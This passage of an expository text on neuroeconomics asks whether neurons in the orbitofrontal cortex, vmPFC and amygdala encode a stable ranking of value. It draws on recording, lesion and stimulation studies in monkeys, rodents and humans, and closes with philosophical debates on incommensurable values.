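Neural data can also help decide between utility curves when choices alone do not. Ana's indifference between 36 euros and an even chance of 100 euros gave the 36 euros a utility of 0.5 under expected utility theory and 0.42 under prospect theory. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2026), in *Full dopamine coding of basic economic subjective value*, found that the dopamine signal in monkeys combined utility with distorted probabilities, as prospect theory proposes, and closely matched each animal's choices. *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* reports that the same kind of model can describe the activity of single neurons in the striatum and OFC. If these signals drive choice, they support the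 prospect theory curve, at least for monkeys.

### One region for many rewards

If the brain has a common currency for value, the same activity should track the value of very different things. Dino Levy and Glimcher pooled thirteen fMRI studies in 2012 and found a part of the vmPFC and neighbouring OFC where activity followed value across types of reward. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list trade-offs from imaging experiments that include money against food, money against delay, and the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue.

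This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared scale than it looks. The smallest unit in a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so one group could respond to food and a separate group to money in the same spot. Averaging can also hide a value signal. *Double dissociation of value computations in orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate neurons*, by Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis, reports that some prefrontal neurons fired more for better choices and others fired less, so the signal disappeared when their activity was averaged.

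Results also differ between species. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that scans of people often show value signals nearer the midline than recordings in monkeys do, and they could not explain why. In rats, different OFC cells respond to the amount of food and the delay before it arrives. This is compatible with Shizgal and Conover's evidence that rats compare sugar and brain stimulation on one scale, but it suggests that the scale is somewhere other than the OFC.

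### Inconsistent choices in the scanner

People's choices rarely fit any ranking perfectly, so a good account of value signals should also explain where the inconsistency comes from. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people while each divided tokens between two accounts on 108 budget lines, much as Choi and Kariv's participants did. None of them satisfied GARP, but their choices were far from random. Removing the violations required shrinking budgets by about 4% for the median person, compared with 52% for simulated random choosers.

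The researchers built an index for each trial because an index for all of a person's choices can't be matched with brain activity on a single trial. They measured how far the person's choices were from the best-fitting utility function, then left out one choice and measured again. If the budgets had to shrink by 4.0% with trial 50 and 3.7% without it, trial 50 would score 0.3 percentage points.

In the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, activity rose both with the value of what a person chose and with how inconsistent the choice was. The region that tracked both made up 28.7% of the region that tracked value. Kurtz-David and colleagues infer that the computation of value is noisy, so a random fluctuation sometimes makes a worse option look best and the person chooses it. The noise would then be in the utilities, as in a random utility model, rather than in the hand movements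 that control the cursor.

The evidence fits this account, but it also fits other explanations. The anterior cingulate also responds to how difficult a choice is, and people may make worse mistakes when choosing is hard. The researchers adjusted for response time, which partly addresses this problem. They also looked for the overlap in each person separately and found it in 24 of the 33, but they used a very lenient statistical threshold.

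### Unreliable neurons, reliable populations

A brain region's value signal could come from many neurons that each follow the animal's preferences, or from neurons that follow them only when combined. In *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* (2023), Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and Wolfram Schultz compared these possibilities in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex.

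Their test relies on the continuity axiom, one of the conditions for lottery utility. Suppose a monkey finds a 40% chance of 0.6 ml of juice exactly as good as 0.3 ml for certain. A neuron that encodes the monkey's values should then fire equally for both options. If it instead fired equally for the certain 0.3 ml and a 50% chance of 0.6 ml, it would be tracking the average amount of juice, which doesn't match this monkey's choices.

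Individual neurons carried many kinds of value signals, which largely did not match the monkeys' choices, but the population as a whole matched them well. For example, suppose a monkey is indifferent between a certain juice reward and a gamble with probability p when p = 0.4. Two neurons both fire at 50 × p spikes per second for the gamble, but for the certain juice, one fires at 10 and the other at 30. The first fires equally for both options at p = 0.2 and the second at p = 0.6, so neither matches the monkey's choices. Their average rate for the certain juice is 20, which equals their rate for the gamble at p = 0.4, so the average does match.

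Results from the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, show how large such errors can be. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, compared neurons' indifference points with those of the monkeys 170 times. The average difference was only 0.008, but the standard deviation was 0.29. When a monkey was indifferent at a probability of 0.5, a neuron's indifference point could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. Some neurons were still informative on their own, since 16 of the 28 that responded to both the size and the probability of a reward had indifference points that rose and fell with the monkey's.

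So if these areas contain an ordering, it is probably not in any single neuron. The obvious alternative is the population, but the average purchases of Becker's random shoppers fitted a utility function that no shopper had. Similarly, a ranking that exists only in a researcher's average of many neurons might play no part in producing choices.

A neuron can receive input from thousands of others and respond to their combined activity, whereas nothing in Becker's market chooses according to the average. The population of neurons meets the use condition for an inner ordering if later neurons combine its signals in roughly the right way and this affects what the animal does. A plain average would not be enough, because some neurons fire less for better options. Researchers reverse these neurons' signals before averaging, and the brain would need to do something equivalent. For example, these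 neurons could inhibit the cells that the others excite.

Some evidence supports such a connection. If offer value cells feed into the decision, a monkey choosing between apple juice and another juice it values almost equally should take apple slightly more often when its apple cells happen to be firing strongly. *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015) reports a small correlation of this kind for single cells. Simulations in that paper reproduced it by combining many cells in a plausible way, so we should expect a small correlation if each cell has only a little influence. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that researchers at Rutgers University found a consistent relationship between monkeys' choices and the value signals of groups of OFC neurons. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal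 cortex*, found that different combinations of the same neurons represent an offer's value and the monkey's choice, so later circuits could read one without the other.

Reading value out of a population of neurons does not show that the population itself ranks the offers. If some neurons register how much juice is on offer and others how likely it is, a researcher can combine their signals to rank the offers as the monkey does. The researcher could do the same with the pictures on the monkey's screen, which also show the amount and the probability. For the population to count as ranking the offers, a single fixed way of combining its signals should also give the right ranking for offers that the researcher did not use to find it, and the monkey's choices have to depend on the result.

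Researchers also disagree about what the population of neurons encodes. The dominant view is that the neurons together encode one number for each option. *A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a 2026 preprint, tests the alternative that they represent a range of possible values, some more probable than others. An animal could still rank its options by the middle of each range. But if the ranges for two options overlapped, their ranking would be uncertain in the brain itself, not just in the researcher's estimate.

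### What else rises with value

Hayden and Niv doubt that any of this activity represents value as an abstract quantity that lets the brain compare all goods. One of their objections is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. A monkey offered more juice may pay more attention, become more excited and move faster. Experimenters could mistake a neuron that responds to any of these changes for one that represents value.

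McGinty, Rangel and Newsome (2016), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Value Signals Depend on Fixation Location during Free Viewing*, recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while monkeys looked wherever they liked. The neurons signalled the distance of the monkey's gaze from a cue almost as strongly as the cue's value, and in some cells the value signal grew when the monkey looked straight at the cue.

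Correlations can also arise by accident. Suppose a neuron's firing rises slowly over an hour because the electrode shifts, while the value of the left-hand option also rises because the monkey is learning. The two will correlate even though they are unconnected, and a statistical test that treats every trial as independent will greatly overstate the significance of the correlation. According to the published reviews of *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed in 2018 how this can distort evidence that neurons encode the values of actions.

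Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. When Grabenhorst and colleagues adjusted for how long one monkey licked in anticipation of juice, the number of neurons that coded probability fell from six to five, and the number that coded reward size fell from nine to eight. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad ruled out left and right as an explanation. But experimenters can't control for everything. Hayden and Niv give the example of attention that shifts without eye movement.

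A better reply is that the closest matches between neural signals and choices are too specific for most rival explanations. Excitement may well increase with the amount of juice, but to explain Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz's population signal, it would also have to be equal for a guaranteed reward and a gamble exactly when that monkey is indifferent between them. Excitement that did this would carry the same information as value, and if it also steered the monkey's choice, it would meet the conditions for an inner ordering. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the neurons encode value, rather than attention or excitement, more than the claim that they contain a ranking. It still applies fully to a signal that appears only after another process has made the choice.

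### When the alternative changes

Hayden and Niv also point out that a neuron's response to an option can depend on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys pairs of foods. One monkey preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal. Some OFC neurons fired weakly for apple in blocks of trials where the other food was raisins, and strongly for apple where the other food was cereal. Such a neuron seems to signal which of the two foods is better rather than how good apple is, so it can't give apple a fixed place in a ranking.

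Padoa-Schioppa and Cai favour another explanation, range adaptation, in which a neuron spreads its limited range of firing rates over the values currently on offer. Suppose cereal, apple and raisin are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a neuron can fire at 0 to 40 spikes per second. When the foods are cereal and apple, the values range from 1 to 2, so the neuron fires at 40 for apple. When they are apple and raisin, the values range from 2 to 3, so it fires at 0 for apple. A neuron that fully adapted to the range would therefore give the same results as one that only registered which food was better.

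The explanations make different predictions if the alternative changes from one trial to the next, because full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used three juices and mixed the pairs within a session. Cells that encoded the value of one juice responded to it in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. They call this menu invariance, and it is the stability condition for an inner ordering, stated in a form that can be tested in neurons. An animal that always takes the option with the highest menu-invariant value must have transitive preferences.

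Hayden and Niv reply that most findings still suggest a relative code. When experimenters present two offers one after the other, neurons' response to the second often reflects the difference in value between them. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) that responded this way. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that 28% of neurons in the medial OFC encoded relative value. One of them fired more when a risky option improved and less when the safe alternative improved.

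A brain that compares two values will contain both the values and the result of comparing them, so finding the result doesn't show that the values are missing. Recordings from the human brain suggest that it contains both. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity at some sites in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the value of the current snack, while activity at others depended on the value of earlier ones. The time of measurement matters too. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports recordings from a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Early activity there depended on which options were available, but activity late in the monkey's gaze did not.

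Range adaptation also creates a puzzle for those who use it as a defence. Suppose apple cells and grape cells both fire 10 spikes per second for each drop, and the monkey likes the two juices equally. The experimenter then doubles the largest apple offer. The apple cells adapt and fire only 5 spikes per second for each drop, while the grape cells don't change. If the monkey took the juice whose cells fired more, it would now need two drops of apple to give up one of grape. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys don't change their preferences like this, and concludes that the circuit corrects for adaptation somewhere before the choice. If so, the inner ordering is in the firing rates of the offer value cells together with the correction, not in those rates alone.

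### Divisive normalization

A signal can also depend on the menu through divisive normalization, in which the brain divides the value of each option by a total. In a common version, the response to option i is

Rᵢ = vᵢ / (σ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where σ is a positive constant. The constant matters because without it, a single option would always get a response of v/v = 1, however good it was. With σ = 10, an option worth 10 gets 0.5 when it is alone and an option worth 30 gets 0.75, so the response still carries information about value.

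As in the earlier example of the three fruits, a valuable extra option doesn't change the order of the others but should make mistakes between them more common. In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher reported that people choosing among three snacks chose the better of the top two less reliably when the worst snack was more valuable.

In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect in two preregistered experiments, a direct replication and an eye-tracking study. People looked more at the third option when it was more valuable, but it did not make them worse at choosing between the other two. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that their own analysis of these choices did show normalization, which Gluth and his colleagues disputed.

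The failed replication weakens the claim that normalization causes inconsistent choices. Neurons may still normalize, because a later stage could undo the effect, as seems to happen with range adaptation. Even if normalization does affect choices, the choices could still come from one stable ranking that is harder to read when the menu is rich.

### Juices or their values

Hayden and Niv also object that a neuron may respond to which juice is on offer rather than to its value. They note that some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relation to value. We would expect this pattern if each neuron fired at an arbitrary rate for each juice. A neuron's firing rates for three juices can fall in six orders, two of which match the monkey's ranking or its reverse, so a third of such neurons would appear to encode value by chance.

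Testing more options makes such luck less likely. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, recorded from 694 OFC neurons in monkeys choosing between bundles of two juices, such as blackcurrant and grape. They tested each neuron with an average of 15 bundles. As in the 2017 study of monkeys' choices, they first found which bundles a monkey liked equally. They then looked for neurons that responded equally to bundles the monkey liked equally, and whose response changed steadily from worse bundles to better ones.

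Some neurons fired more for a preferred bundle of blackcurrant and grape juice than for a bundle with more blackcurrant, and also more than for one with more grape, so their firing could not have tracked the amount of either juice alone. A neuron with arbitrary responses to nine bundles, three at each of three levels of preference, would separate the levels in the right order or its reverse only once in 840 times by chance.

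One part of the test is fairly easy to pass. The researchers counted responses to equally preferred bundles as similar if they found no statistically significant difference between them. A neuron can meet this standard because its responses are noisy, but it would still have to pass the other parts.

Satiety provides an even more direct test, because it changes how much a monkey values a juice without changing the juice. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) report in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* that when monkeys had drunk enough for their preferences to shift, the responses of OFC neurons shifted accordingly. A neuron that registered only the identity of a juice would have kept responding as before. Some OFC neurons, such as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's taste cells, do encode identity, but identity can't explain all the signals that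 researchers have attributed to value.

### Value without preference

Hayden and Niv argue that even if the activity of some neurons matched a monkey's preferences perfectly, and kept matching them as they changed, we could not say whether those neurons encoded value or preference. To find out, we would need a case in which value and preference differ. But they can never differ if we measure value by preference, and we have no other agreed way to measure it. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

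Hayden and Niv think preference differs from economic worth, because people's preferences can change when the goods do not. In experiments by Tom Schonberg and colleagues, people learned to press a button quickly when a tone accompanied certain pictures of snacks. They later chose those snacks more often, though the snacks had not changed. Activity in areas associated with value, including the orbitofrontal cortex, also changes after such training. This suggests to Hayden and Niv that the activity follows preference and not economic worth.

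Researchers can avoid part of this circle by measuring preference in one setting and testing neurons in another. Stauffer and his colleagues measured utility from choices between lotteries and safe rewards, and this measure predicted how dopamine neurons would respond to juice. Grabenhorst and colleagues measured indifference points in a choice task, mostly on separate days, and used them to predict how groups of amygdala neurons would respond when the monkeys had no choice to make. These predictions could have failed. We trust thermometers for a similar reason, because mercury, alcohol and electrical thermometers agree even though nobody can check any of them against temperature itself.

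This reply establishes that a stable quantity appears in more than one setting. It doesn't separate value from preference, but an inner ordering doesn't require that separation. If training makes someone choose a snack more often by raising its place in the ranking that determines their choices, a signal for that ranking should change too. The relativity problem is serious for anyone who wants to use the brain to discover what is good for people, apart from what they choose.

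In the non-choice task, only 6% of the amygdala neurons encoded both the size and the probability of a reward. When the monkeys had to choose, 12% did so for the first offer and 24% for the second. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in other ways, but Grabenhorst and colleagues also conclude that whether neurons combine size and probability depends on whether the animal has to make a decision. This counts somewhat against Padoa-Schioppa and Cai's proposal that the OFC computes the value of any good that matters to the animal, whether or not it faces a choice, though the amygdala may work differently from the OFC. It fits better with Slovic's view that people construct preferences when they need them.

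### Adding values

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey learns that one picture means 0.1 ml of juice, a second also means 0.1 ml, and a third means 0.2 ml. It then sees the first two together for the first time. If a group of neurons encodes value, it should respond to the new pair as it does to the third picture. There would be no reason to expect this if the neurons encoded the identity of each picture instead. Hayden and Niv would be more convinced if the response stayed the same after the experimenter had made the monkey prefer one of the pictures, for example by showing it more often.

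They wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had run this test. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' experiments with bundles come close, because the neurons they recorded combined two juices into one signal. But the monkeys had plenty of practice with bundles, and the researchers tested whether equally preferred bundles produced equal responses. Neither these experiments nor the later ones on the amygdala and dopamine neurons tested whether two familiar cues would add up when first shown together.

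Passing the test would also prove less than Hayden and Niv suggest. Two cues for 0.1 ml and one cue for 0.2 ml predict the same amount of the same juice, so a neuron that tracked only the volume of juice would pass. Passing would rule out that the neuron encodes the pictures used as cues, but it would not show that the neuron could put juice and food on one scale.

A stronger version of the test would combine different goods. If a monkey's choices show that it likes 0.1 ml of grape juice as much as 0.2 ml of blackcurrant, the neurons should respond equally to these two offers, and an experimenter could use the monkey's choices to predict their response to a new combination. Simply adding the values of the juices would often give the wrong prediction, however. Some of Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' monkeys preferred a mixture of two juices to a bundle consisting mostly of one, so the value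 of a bundle was not the sum of fixed values for its parts. Failing either version of the test would not rule out an inner ordering, because a brain can rank its options without being able to add their values.

### A shared scale without conversion

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts that the OFC represents reward value but rejects the idea that it converts all rewards into a common currency. He thinks the brain keeps different rewards separate but puts them on the same scale. Fabian Grabenhorst, Rolls and colleagues reported imaging evidence for this in 2010. They scanned people tasting flavours or feeling warmth on the hand, and found parts of the OFC where activity rose with pleasantness to the same extent for both.

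Rolls argues that the brain keeps rewards separate because an animal has to know what it is pursuing. If thirst and hunger produced only an amount of value, the animal could tell that one option was worth 8 and another 5, but those numbers would not direct it to water. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* proposes that the OFC represents value on a continuous scale, while the vmPFC is involved in choosing between values.

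Similarly, a shop can price bread and milk in euros, so that anyone can compare them, without turning either into cash. Whether Rolls's separate signals count as a common currency depends on the definition. They would not count for Hayden and Niv, who require an abstract code that is the same for every kind of good. But if a common currency only has to be a single quantity that all options have in some amount, the strength of the reward signal could be one, provided that equal strengths mean equal value for every reward.

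Newer recordings make it look unlikely that the brain uses the same code for the value of every option, at least in single neurons. Researchers compared responses to risky and safe options in five brain regions in macaques and found no detectable overlap between the two codes in any region, even for options that the animal valued equally. The brain can still compare the options, but some later process must relate the two codes. An inner ordering of risky and safe options would then depend on how the brain reads both codes, and recording the strength of either one would not reveal it.

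## What happens when value areas are damaged or stimulated

A brain signal can follow an animal's values closely and still have no effect on what the animal chooses. A speedometer's needle rises and falls with the car's speed, but pushing the needle up doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether choices depend on a value signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the choices change.

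Two findings show why recording brain activity isn't enough to tell what an area does. In brain scans, activity in the vmPFC rises with how pleasant people find food, money or music. Yet *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of studies of people with vmPFC damage, found little evidence that such damage reduces pleasure. In one gambling task, patients with this damage still rated their winnings as pleasant. People also tend to choose whatever they look at longest, and the vmPFC carries a signal that reflects this. But *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2015), a study of 33 people with frontal damage, found that vmPFC damage had no effect on this bias, while damage higher up near the midline made it stronger.

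### Which option wins, and how reliably

For the monkey described earlier, one drop of grape juice is worth three of apple. Offered four drops of apple or one of grape, it takes the apple 90% of the time. If an experimenter strengthens only the signal for apple, the monkey might become indifferent at two drops instead of three, which changes the juice it prefers for some offers. If the experimenter instead adds noise to both signals, the monkey's choices may become less consistent while the exchange rate between the juices stays the same. It would still be indifferent at three drops of apple, but might take four drops only 70% of the time.

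A loss of consistency is weak evidence that an intervention has reached an inner ordering. Ana would choose less consistently if she misread the labels without her glasses, even though her ranking of the drinks hadn't changed. A shift in the exchange rate is better evidence, especially if the experimenter predicted its direction. Poor eyesight or tiredness would give the monkey no reason to favour apple in particular.

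### Patients who change their minds

The review describes a patient known as EVR who, after damage to this part of the brain, could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still could not choose.

Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a test from experimental economics to measure how often people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC and OFC, violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The damage made violations more likely, and the researchers concluded that the region plays a critical part in maximizing value.

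But someone who has no ranking and someone whose ranking keeps changing will both violate GARP. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to distinguish the two cases. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each choice was between two artworks, two chocolate bars or two gambles. For five items of each kind, every pair came up 15 times, so the researchers could estimate how often each person would choose one item over another.

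If a person draws on a transitive ranking for each choice, even a different one every time, then for any items X, Y and Z

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts X over Y and Y over Z also puts X over Z, so it scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. No other ranking scores more, so the average over several rankings can't be above 1 either. The woman in the earlier example, who switches between three rankings of drinks, just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone whose choices reliably form a cycle fails, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

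None of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage found a significant violation of transitivity, compared with 5 of the 60 on healthy people. However, Yu and colleagues estimated from choices and response times that the patients' decisions were about a third noisier than healthy people's, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They concluded that the region keeps preferences stable but that people can have transitive preferences without it.

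This conclusion is a little too strong, because noise makes the test easier to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass. If the person whose choices go round in a circle became more erratic, so that 90% fell to 60% and 10% rose to 40%, the score would fall from 1.7 to 0.8, which is also a pass. Passing therefore means more when a person's choices are far from even. One patient took each of four artworks over the fifth at least 93% of the time, but chose almost evenly among those four. This patient seems to have had a rough ranking with several near ties.

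It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to ventromedial damage. When people chose once between each pair of items from a larger set, those with ventromedial damage went against their own overall ranking in about 10% of choices, compared with 9% for people with other frontal damage and 6% for healthy people. Half of the patients with frontal damage had also lived with it for more than ten years, which gave them time to adapt.

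Yu and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial region may help people remember what they chose before. If so, it could normally keep preferences stable without storing values. Suppose Ana chooses coffee over tea today because she remembers doing so yesterday. Losing that memory would make her choices less consistent, even if she liked both drinks as much as before.

### When damage changes what people want

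Some studies find that damage also changes which option people choose. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* compared how 12 patients and 41 healthy people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The patients were less willing to wait, although both groups became more patient when they imagined personal events at the time of the later payment. Other studies in the review found no such difference between patients and healthy people. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients chose between resting and making an effort for a reward, and the damage made them less willing to work when the reward went to someone else.

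An inner ordering should also change with a person's needs, and here the evidence of a deficit is more consistent. According to the review, patients kept choosing pictures associated with a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They also had trouble when a picture that used to bring rewards stopped doing so. These choices may be orderly, but they follow an outdated ranking.

The neurologist Lesley Fellows and her colleagues have studied how patients value things with several features. Suppose Ana likes milk or lemon in her tea, but finds the two together disgusting because the milk curdles. If milk and lemon are each worth 2 to her and the combination is worth −3, she can't work out its value by adding up the parts. The review reports recent evidence that vmPFC damage impairs choices when value depends on a combination like this, but not when people can add up the values of the features.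 This may explain why patients weighed the qualities of artworks unusually but chose normally among houses described by a list of features. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) likewise conclude in *Under construction* that the vmPFC, the OFC and the lateral prefrontal cortex matter for judging the value of complex options.

If this is right, the vmPFC helps people work out where a complicated option belongs in their ranking. They could still rank simpler options without it, which would fit the review's observation that most effects of vmPFC damage on choice are small.

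### Currents in the monkey's OFC

In monkeys, experimenters can interfere with neurons for less than a second at a time, which leaves the brain no time to reorganise. They can then compare trials with and without the interference. In 2020, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed a current through the OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*). They could not stimulate only the neurons for one juice, because neurons for different juices lie side by side.

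In one experiment, monkeys saw two offers one after the other. When researchers applied a strong current of at least 100 microamperes during one offer, the monkeys chose the other offer more often. The researchers think the current disrupted the monkeys' valuation of the offer on the screen.

The other experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamperes and a prediction based on range adaptation. Suppose the neurons for each juice spread their firing, up to 40 spikes per second, over the values on offer, and the current adds 4 spikes to both groups:

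| | Apple | Grape |
|---|---|---|
| Values on offer in the session | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| Spikes for each unit of value | 10 | 4 |
| Value that 4 extra spikes add | 0.4 | 1 |

If both juices are worth 3, the current should make the monkey treat apple as worth 3.4 and grape as worth 4, and so choose grape. The current should therefore favour whichever juice has the wider range of values. It did so over 97 sessions with two monkeys, and the shift was larger when the ranges differed more. The monkeys also responded faster, as they normally do for better offers.

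A referee in the published *Peer Review File* suggested another explanation. The juice with the wider range might also be the one the monkey usually chose, and a monkey that couldn't process the offers might fall back on its usual choice. Ballesta and colleagues looked at sessions in which the monkeys chose the two juices about equally often, and the effect remained. In 33 pairs of sessions, they also kept the juices and the electrode the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The shift in choices usually followed the change in ranges.

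This is the best evidence so far that value signals in the OFC meet the use condition for an inner ordering. The researchers used the way the neurons encode value to predict which juice would be chosen more often. A general disturbance would not favour one juice in one session and the other in the next.

It is less certain that the OFC also compares the values. The strong current made choices more erratic when it came during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two. But another referee pointed out that strong currents can disturb nerve fibres that only pass through the area, and argued that to compare the offers, the OFC would have to hold the value of the first while the second was on the screen. Ballesta and colleagues agreed that the cells for the first offer don't stay active that long, and speculated that other brain areas, or the connections between neurons, store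 its value in the meantime.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamperes to address the problem of passing fibres. Stimulation during the second offer, but not the first, again made choices more erratic, without changing the exchange rate, the response times or the number of errors. Oddly, 25 and 50 microamperes had not made choices more erratic, although weaker and stronger currents did. The researchers suggest that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons and so upset a balance that stronger currents preserve. They also acknowledge that other areas may help to compare values.

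### Rats that choose normally and mice that don't

Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between sugar water and plain water, using odours to signal the type and amount of each drink. On average, the mice treated one drop of sugar water as worth about 2.4 drops of plain water. The researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that silence the lateral orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). All seven mice became less consistent in their choices, and the relative value they placed on the two drinks varied more from session to session. The light did not have this effect on three other mice whose cells did not respond to it.

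Without the lateral OFC, five of the seven mice showed a stronger bias towards one side. Many also relied more on their previous choice, either repeating it or switching away from it. They seem to have fallen back on something like Ana's habit of pressing the leftmost button. (The mice might also have had trouble smelling the offers. Kuwabara and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out.)

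Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*) silenced the medial OFC in rats and found no effect on choices between goods. They had already silenced the lateral OFC in the same task, also without effect. To check that they had silenced the medial OFC, they also gave the rats a task in which each reward takes more work than the last, and the silencing disrupted behaviour in that task.

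Kuwabara and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment on the lateral OFC. It used a virus to make neurons sensitive to light, a method they say works less reliably in rats than in mice. The rats did the choice task first, and the virus had more time to spread before the control task. A successful control would therefore not show that the lateral OFC had been silent during the earlier choices. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the medial OFC.

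Species alone doesn't explain the conflict between the rat and mouse results. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the ventrolateral OFC and part of the striatum for economic choices. This result matters partly because it comes from a different laboratory than the mouse experiment and the monkey experiments, which Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory carried out.

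Whether an animal needs the OFC to choose may also depend on how well it knows its options. In 2020, Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and others reported that rats needed the lateral OFC when they first chose between unfamiliar foods, but not once their preferences were established. A rat that has seen the same offers many times may have learned a separate response to each, as Ana could at her machine, and so no longer need the OFC.

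Familiarity can't explain everything, because Kuwabara and colleagues' mice had also trained on the full task for at least five days and always chose between the same two drinks. But the amounts and sides kept changing, so the mice may have had more to work out on each trial than the rats did. An experimenter could test this by training animals on a few offers, silencing the OFC, and then adding new amounts of the same drinks. If the animals had memorised their responses, they should do well on the old offers and badly on the new ones.

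### What silencing an area can't settle

The mouse experiments show that an area can be necessary for consistent choice, but not that it contains the ranking. The area might supply information about the offers to the ranking, or pass the result on to the muscles. Conversely, rats that choose normally without part of the OFC may be using another copy of the ranking elsewhere in the brain, or no ranking at all.

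Stimulation provides better evidence, but the monkeys in Ballesta and colleagues' study chose between only two juices in each session. The results could come from a signal that favored one of those two juices over the other without ranking anything else. A stronger test would raise the value of one juice and offer it against several others. If apple is worth 5, grape 6 and cherry 8, a current that adds 2 to apple alone should make the monkey choose apple over grape but still choose cherry over apple.

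## One scale of motivation or several

A monkey might rank apple, grape and cherry juice on one scale but be unable to rank any of them against sleep or safety. People choose between things that differ even more, such as a salary and a friendship. Some philosophers and psychologists deny that a single scale covers such choices, while others doubt that people could make them without one.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

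The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many values, that they can conflict, and that we can't reduce them all to one. In *Conflicts of values*, Bernard Williams separates several things people might mean by calling such values incommensurable. The mildest is that no common measure settles every conflict between them. The most extreme is that nobody can ever settle such a conflict rationally, which Williams thought went too far.

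The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if we can't compare them at all. The first doesn't imply the second. As she told 3:AM Magazine, no unit may measure both writing the Great American Novel and eating a slice of pizza, but writing the novel could still be better. An ordering needs comparisons but no units, so incommensurable options can all have a place in one. If some options are incomparable, even a correct ranking has gaps. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" more strictly, for options that aren't equally good although neither is better.)

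Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we just don't know which. Others think it is indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang accepts Raz's judgement about the careers but thinks we can still compare them, because besides better, worse and equal there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could run from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare the last sculptor with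 Mozart, and Chang thinks no single small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so we can compare Michelangelo with Mozart too. Her critics reject this argument, which resembles the argument that losing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

All of this is about how good the careers are, which is separate from how a person ranks them. Someone might rank incomparable careers on a whim, or have no ranking of comparable ones because they have never thought about them.

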